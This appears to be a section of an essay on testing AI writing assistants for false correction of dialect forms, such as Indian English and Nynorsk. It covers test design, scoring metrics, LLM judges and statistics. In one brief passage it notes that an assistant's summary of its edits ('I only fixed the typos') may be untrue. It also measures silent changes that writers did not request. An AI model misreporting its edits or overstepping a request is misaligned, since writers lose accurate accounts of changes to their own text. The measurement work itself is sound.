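One of the document's defaults could work against smaller varieties. The model should generally assume that users have preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". A global chatbot might therefore assume that users prefer American phrasing. The document says implicit instructions override such assumptions. An email full of Indian English could count as an implicit instruction, but only if the model treats the phrasing as a choice rather than a set of mistakes.

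One example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows a model answering a Korean question in Korean, although the example is mainly about leaving out irrelevant American political context. These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that December, according to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is less rule-based. It says that a user who wants to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so Claude should not make substantive edits to its content. This protects a writer's argument more clearly than their dialect, because a model could replace "do the needful" to improve the flow without changing the content.

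Another passage may help dialect writers more. Claude should respect preferences that users wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. This could naturally extend to a writer's variety of English, although the example concerns only code. Claude should also ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not more often than necessary on simple tasks.

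The constitution allows a company that builds a product on Claude to prevent users from changing the language of its replies. Askell and colleagues also discuss a case in which the company has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user then writes in French. The company may have wanted English whatever the user's language, or it may have cared only about formality and not thought of French speakers. If nothing else in the instructions shows which it meant, Claude might reply formally in both languages. This makes the reply twice as long, but the user can read it and the company gets the English it may have wanted.

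Other company statements set broader goals. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says AI should speak local languages with local accents and reflect cultural norms and values. Manyika (2026), in *AI for everyone in every language*, describes Google's aim of building models that understand languages "exactly as they are expressed". Good editing requires more than understanding, since a model can interpret "do the needful" correctly and still replace it.

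None of these documents guarantees how a product will behave. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

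## How to test a writing assistant for false correction

A company that tells its assistant to respect a writer's variety of English needs a test to find out whether the assistant does. For example, a team testing how an assistant treats work emails from India can use traps, which are correct but uncommon forms, as in Språkrådet's tests of Norwegian spelling checkers. Unlike Norwegian, Indian English has no official dictionaries that settle which forms are correct, so the team needs people who use the variety to decide.

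### Collecting the texts

The team should start by collecting emails from many different writers, with their permission. The writers should have typed them without autocorrect or a chatbot, which might already have removed the forms the team wants to test.

The team also needs a comparison set, such as emails by British writers, that includes some rare but correct forms. For example, "It is important that he go" is correct formal English, but a checker might change "go" to "goes". If the assistant changes such forms as often as it changes "prepone", it is probably biased against rare forms in general rather than Indian English in particular.

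Software can also turn standard English into dialect, which is much cheaper than collecting emails but less reliable. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that many native linguists who were shown dialogues made this way found the grammar too extreme or wrongly applied. The conversion rules came from a database that lists several plural forms of "you" without matching them to dialects, so "y'all" appeared where "youse" was correct. Artificial dialect can also make a model look better than it is. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two studies in which artificial dialect understated the effects of real dialect.

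### Labelling errors and variants

Speakers of Indian English then label each unusual form as an error or a variant. *DialectGen* (2025), a test of systems that generate images and other media from text, shows one way to choose the speakers. It accepted only people who named a dialect as their own and whose answers to a quiz matched that dialect. Two of them independently checked each item, which stayed in the test only if both approved it.

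The labellers should see the whole email and know who it was for. *VALUE* (2022) converted standard test sentences, some of them from news articles, into African American English. Some annotators rejected forms that may have been grammatical, because they weren't used to seeing dialect in a newspaper.

The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) points out that what the writer meant also matters. Someone who writes that they "sat in the talk" may have left out "on", or may mean that they found a seat while others stood. The writer is usually the best person to ask, but can be wrong.

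Labellers will disagree about some forms. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a grammar and translation test for 30 languages, avoided this problem by discarding any sentence that drew even one objection. Three linguists per language wrote the sentences and checked each other's work, and about 17 percent failed. The test also leaves out languages without one settled standard, such as Kurdish, and Norwegian is not among the 30.

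The team should keep the forms that labellers dispute, because false correction is most likely to go unnoticed in them. Dropping them would give a cleaner answer key, but the team can instead calculate the rate of false correction twice, counting the disputed forms first as errors and then as variants. Suppose the labellers agree that 300 forms are variants and dispute another 50, and the assistant changes 30 of the first group and 40 of the second. The rate is 10 percent (30 out of 300) in the first calculation and 20 percent (70 out of 350) in the second.

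### The same texts under several requests

The team now gives the assistant each email under at least three conditions. The team asks it to "fix typos" in the first, asks it to "improve this" in the second, and doesn't ask for edits in the third. To test a keyboard under the third condition, the team types the email with the default settings. To test a chatbot, the team could ask for the email's sentences as a bulleted list, which doesn't require changing any words.

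Small details of the set-up can affect the results. When Språkrådet pasted text into the school app Skoleskrift, the spelling checker did not switch on, so staff had to type everything by hand. The team should also send a chatbot one email at a time, as a user would. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34 percent of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 51 percent when it received 120 at once. Sending all the emails in one batch to save money would probably make the assistant look more restrained than it is. Chatbots can also edit the same text differently each time, so the team should run each email several times.

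For every change, the team records the original wording, the replacement and whether the assistant flagged the change to the writer. The team also records the direction of the change, for example from Indian to American English, or from a rare form to a common one within Indian English. If the assistant describes its edits, the team should check the description against the actual changes, since a summary such as "I only fixed the typos" may be untrue.

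The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like. Each set of emails contains 100 errors and 300 unusual but valid forms.

| Request | Emails | Errors missed | Valid forms changed | Valid forms changed without telling the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix typos" | Indian | 15 | 30 | 24 |
| "Fix typos" | British | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| "Improve this" | Indian | 5 | 150 | 140 |
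| "Improve this" | British | 5 | 45 | 42 |
| No edits requested | Indian | 90 | 12 | 12 |
| No edits requested | British | 92 | 3 | 3 |

This assistant finds errors about equally well in both sets, but when asked to fix typos, it changes five times as many valid forms in the Indian emails. The last two rows are the clearest evidence of silent normalization because nobody asked for any changes.

### Precision, recall and F0.5

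Researchers who study grammar correction usually combine the two kinds of mistake into one score, F0.5, which they calculate from precision and recall:

precision = right changes / all changes

recall = right changes / all errors

F0.5 combines them, with more weight on precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose a text contains 100 errors. A checker with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4 fixes 40 of them and makes about four wrong changes. A checker with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8 fixes 80 but makes about 53 wrong changes.

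| Checker | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Eager | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The cautious checker scores higher on F0.5, but the eager one scores higher on F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Choosing a score therefore means deciding how bad a wrong change is compared with a missed error.

Recall alone can hide a very large difference between checkers. In *Can advances in NLP lead to worse results for Uralic languages*, Pirinen ran a Finnish translation of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* through several checkers in May 2025. Google Docs had a recall of 0.65. Omorfi, an older kind of checker from Pirinen's own software repository that uses a dictionary and grammar rules, had a recall of 0.68. But Google Docs wrongly flagged 565 words, which gave it a precision of 0.07, while omorfi wrongly flagged only 59, which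 gave it a precision of 0.42. Many of the words that Google Docs rejected were ordinary Finnish compounds, such as "kyynellammikko" ("lake of tears"), or words with several endings.

Even these figures depend on which words are labelled as errors. Pirinen counted dialectal and poetic forms such as "näkkyy", for "näkyy" ("is visible"), as errors because a typical spelling checker would flag them, while acknowledging that not all of them needed fixing in this book. In a test for false correction, a checker would lose points for flagging the same words.

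### Overcorrection by language models

Language models asked to correct grammar often rewrite sentences that were already correct, which researchers call overcorrection. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on learners' essays and on web text, which contained fewer errors. Its recall was about 62 percent on both, but its precision was 52.3 percent on the essays and 19.8 percent on the web text.

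A checker's precision, the share of its changes that are right, depends partly on the ratio of errors to valid forms in the text. A checker that fixes 60 percent of errors and changes 5 percent of valid forms will make 60 right changes and five wrong ones in a text with 100 errors and 100 valid forms, for a precision of 92 percent. In a careful writer's text with ten errors and 400 valid forms, the same checker will make six right changes and 20 wrong ones, for a precision of 23 percent. A team comparing two varieties should therefore divide false corrections by the number of valid forms, as in the table of invented results. Otherwise, it may mistake a difference in the writers' accuracy for a difference in how the checker treats the varieties.

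Goto and colleagues reduced overcorrection by having the model correct each text eight times and keeping only the changes it made repeatedly. On the web text, keeping only the changes it made all eight times raised Llama's precision to 37.9 percent but lowered its recall to 33.1 percent. This method works well for changes that a model makes only some of the time, but it would do little for "prepone" if the model replaced the word every time.

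Asking for minimal edits can also reduce false corrections, but the combined score, F0.5, may not show the improvement. Karpo and Chernodub had Claude Opus 4.6 correct learners' sentences, first with a plain instruction to fix all the errors, and then with an instruction to make minimal edits and not paraphrase. Precision rose from 57.6 to 70.2 percent and recall fell from 51.1 to 30.7 percent, while F0.5 barely moved, from 56.2 to 55.8. Someone who wants to keep their own phrasing would much prefer the second result.

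Models can also be too lenient. Burkert and colleagues asked more than 50 of them whether single sentences contained a grammar or spelling error, and half of the sentences in each language were correct. The models accepted incorrect sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. The linguists had chosen sentences that other models had misjudged, so the results are weak evidence about everyday text. The task was also narrower than editing. A model that answers "no errors" can still replace a phrase when someone asks it to improve the same sentence, so the team should test the request that people will make.

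### How an average hides a small group

In the invented results, "fix typos" changed 10 percent of the valid Indian forms and 2 percent of the British ones. If 95 percent of the valid forms in a company's test come from British emails and the rest from Indian ones, the overall rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10, or 2.4 percent.

Now suppose an update halves the British rate to 1 percent and doubles the Indian rate to 20 percent. The overall rate falls to 1.95 percent, so the company would tell its customers that the assistant had improved, even though its Indian users got twice as many false corrections. Publishing the two rates separately would show the increase. The company could also refuse to release any update that clearly raises the rate for any variety.

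### More than one right answer

Many automatic tests, including the Icelandic one that Språkrådet decided not to copy, compare a program's output with a single correct sentence. The Icelandic test consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in one error. The program receives the sentence with the error, and any difference between its output and the correct sentence lowers its score.

A test that accepts only one correct answer would often be unfair for Norwegian. The words for "school", "first" and "pay" each have two permitted spellings in Nynorsk, so a sentence containing all three has eight correct versions, and the test would penalize seven of them. If the accepted answer used "skole", "først" and "lønn", the test would even reward a program for moving the writer's text toward Bokmål. A collection of texts by learners of Norwegian, which a researcher converted for automatic testing,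 has the same limitation.

Overcorrection scores can count good changes as wrong, because a model may fix a real error in a way that the annotators didn't choose.

Checking each labelled form separately solves most of the problem. For each form, the team lists every permitted version and records whether the assistant kept the writer's version, replaced it with another permitted one, or replaced it with something wrong. Changing "skule" to "skole" is an example of the second outcome. It adds no error, but the team should still count it as an unnecessary change toward the dominant norm.

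### Scores that measure the wrong thing

The team can use a similarity score to check whether a rewrite kept the email's meaning, but not whether it kept the writer's English. In the study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, the model with the highest similarity score also removed the largest share of markers. That study's Identity Erasure Rate measures changes to the writer's English more directly by counting markers, but it covers only expressions that somebody has listed.

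A list causes more trouble when developers use it to build the product as well as to test it. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, demonstrated this with Korean dialects. Han trained models on artificial dialect, which software had made by inserting dialect markers into standard Korean, and compared them with a model trained on real dialect. The question was how much of the real data's benefit the artificial data could provide:

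recovery = (artificial-data model − untrained model) / (real-data model − untrained model)

Han set aside a fifth of the dialect markers and counted only those to measure how much dialect two models produced. Recovery was 91.8 percent for the model trained on artificial text that could include those markers, and 8.1 percent for the model trained on the same amount of text without them. The second model did slightly better on three measures that didn't use the marker list, such as how well a model understood dialect.

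Models rarely write words missing from their training text, as one would expect. The first model's 91.8 percent mostly reflected familiarity with the listed words, although it had looked like a general command of the dialect. By another measure based on the full list, the best model trained on artificial data even beat the one trained on real dialect.

The same thing could happen to an assistant whose developers protect "prepone" and "do the needful" and then test it on those two phrases. To prevent this, the team should keep some of its labelled forms secret from the developers. Burkert and colleagues similarly keep their test sentences private to keep them out of later models' training data.

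### Who judges the results

Counting forms can't show whether the edited email still sounds right, so the team should give speakers the original and the edited version, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they would rather send to the intended reader. The team could also include a human editor's version, since people may otherwise recognize the polished version as a machine's. *DiaLLM* (2026) had two native or near-native speakers of each dialect make 100 blind comparisons. With only two judges, one person's taste could easily decide the result.

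Language models can judge thousands of texts cheaply, but they may share the bias the team is looking for. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models chose between answers to exam questions in 15 languages. The models were most accurate in European languages and least in Swahili and Yoruba. When the two answers were in different languages, most models favoured the English one. The paper didn't test dialects, but a model that favours English over Yoruba may well favour American English over Nigerian English.

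Checking that the judge usually agrees with people is not enough. If 95 percent of the changes are in British emails and the rest are in Indian ones, a judge could be right about every British change, wrong about every Indian one, and still agree with people 95 percent of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a judge that had "substantial agreement" with human raters but still produced a false result that looked highly significant.

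Arawjo recommends using a smaller set of human judgments to correct the model's, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the calculation is

corrected rate = model's rate for all changes + (people's rate − model's rate for the changes both judged)

Suppose a model judges 1,000 changes to Indian emails and calls 10 percent false corrections. Speakers then check a random 100 of those changes and call 30 percent false corrections, while the model had called 12 percent of the same 100 false. The corrected rate is 10 + (30 − 12), or 28 percent. The team needs to do this separately for each variety, because the model's mistakes may differ between them. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate a result.

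### How many forms are enough

Suppose a checker marks six of 30 traps, or 20 percent. With 30 different traps, it might have marked four or nine. A 95 percent confidence interval shows this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a test. For small samples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

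(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of traps and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 10 to 37 percent, so the checker could be fairly tolerant or could reject more than a third of such forms. If it marked 60 of 300 traps, the interval would narrow to between 16 and 25 percent.

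The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails badly when a checker makes no mistakes. In Språkrådet's 2026 test, Word marked none of the 30 traps in Nynorsk, so the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if Word could never mark a correct word. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11 percent for Word and from 17 to 48 percent for Google Docs, which made nine false markings. These intervals don't overlap, so even this small test gives good evidence that Docs was more likely than Word to mark correct words like these.

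These intervals are valid only if each trap is a separate piece of evidence. Thirty emails that all contain "kindly" don't meet that condition, because a checker that rejects the word once will probably reject it every time. Traps from the same email or the same writer may also resemble each other. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such groups makes the interval too narrow, and they recommend a statistical model that accounts for them. The team can reduce the problem from the start by including many writers and many forms, with only a few examples of each.

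### What only use data can show

A test with prepared emails can't show how people respond to a change in their own writing. Pirinen reports that Finns in online forums excuse their mistakes with "autocorrect wrote it, and it is too hard to fix it by hand". To find out how common this is, a company would have to record how often people undo a change.

The undo rate is easy to misread, though. In this invented example, a phone keyboard often changes "prepone" in its first month. The other rows show three possible outcomes six months later.

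| Situation | Times typed | Times changed | Times undone | Undo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| The keyboard has learned the word | 1,200 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| People no longer restore the word | 1,200 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| People have stopped typing the word | 300 | 250 | 100 | 40% |

The undo rate is the same whether the keyboard has improved or people have given up on the word. It is lowest when people let the most changes stand, which a company might take for satisfaction, so the company needs all three counts. Even then, people may type "prepone" less often for another reason, such as having fewer meetings to move. To find out whether the corrections discouraged them, the company could turn autocorrect off for a random group of users and compare how often that group and the other users type the word.

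Collecting these counts reduces users' privacy, because the words come from private messages and sorting users by variety can reveal their ethnicity or where they come from. A phone could count the words itself and send the company only the totals. For a language as small as Cherokee, this may not be enough, because the total for one town could come from a single family.

A safer method is to pay volunteers to let researchers log their corrections for a few weeks, then interview them about the changes they left in place. The volunteers should be able to delete any message before the researchers see it. People who know someone is watching may undo their phones' changes more diligently than usual, so the study would probably underestimate how often people give up on correcting them.
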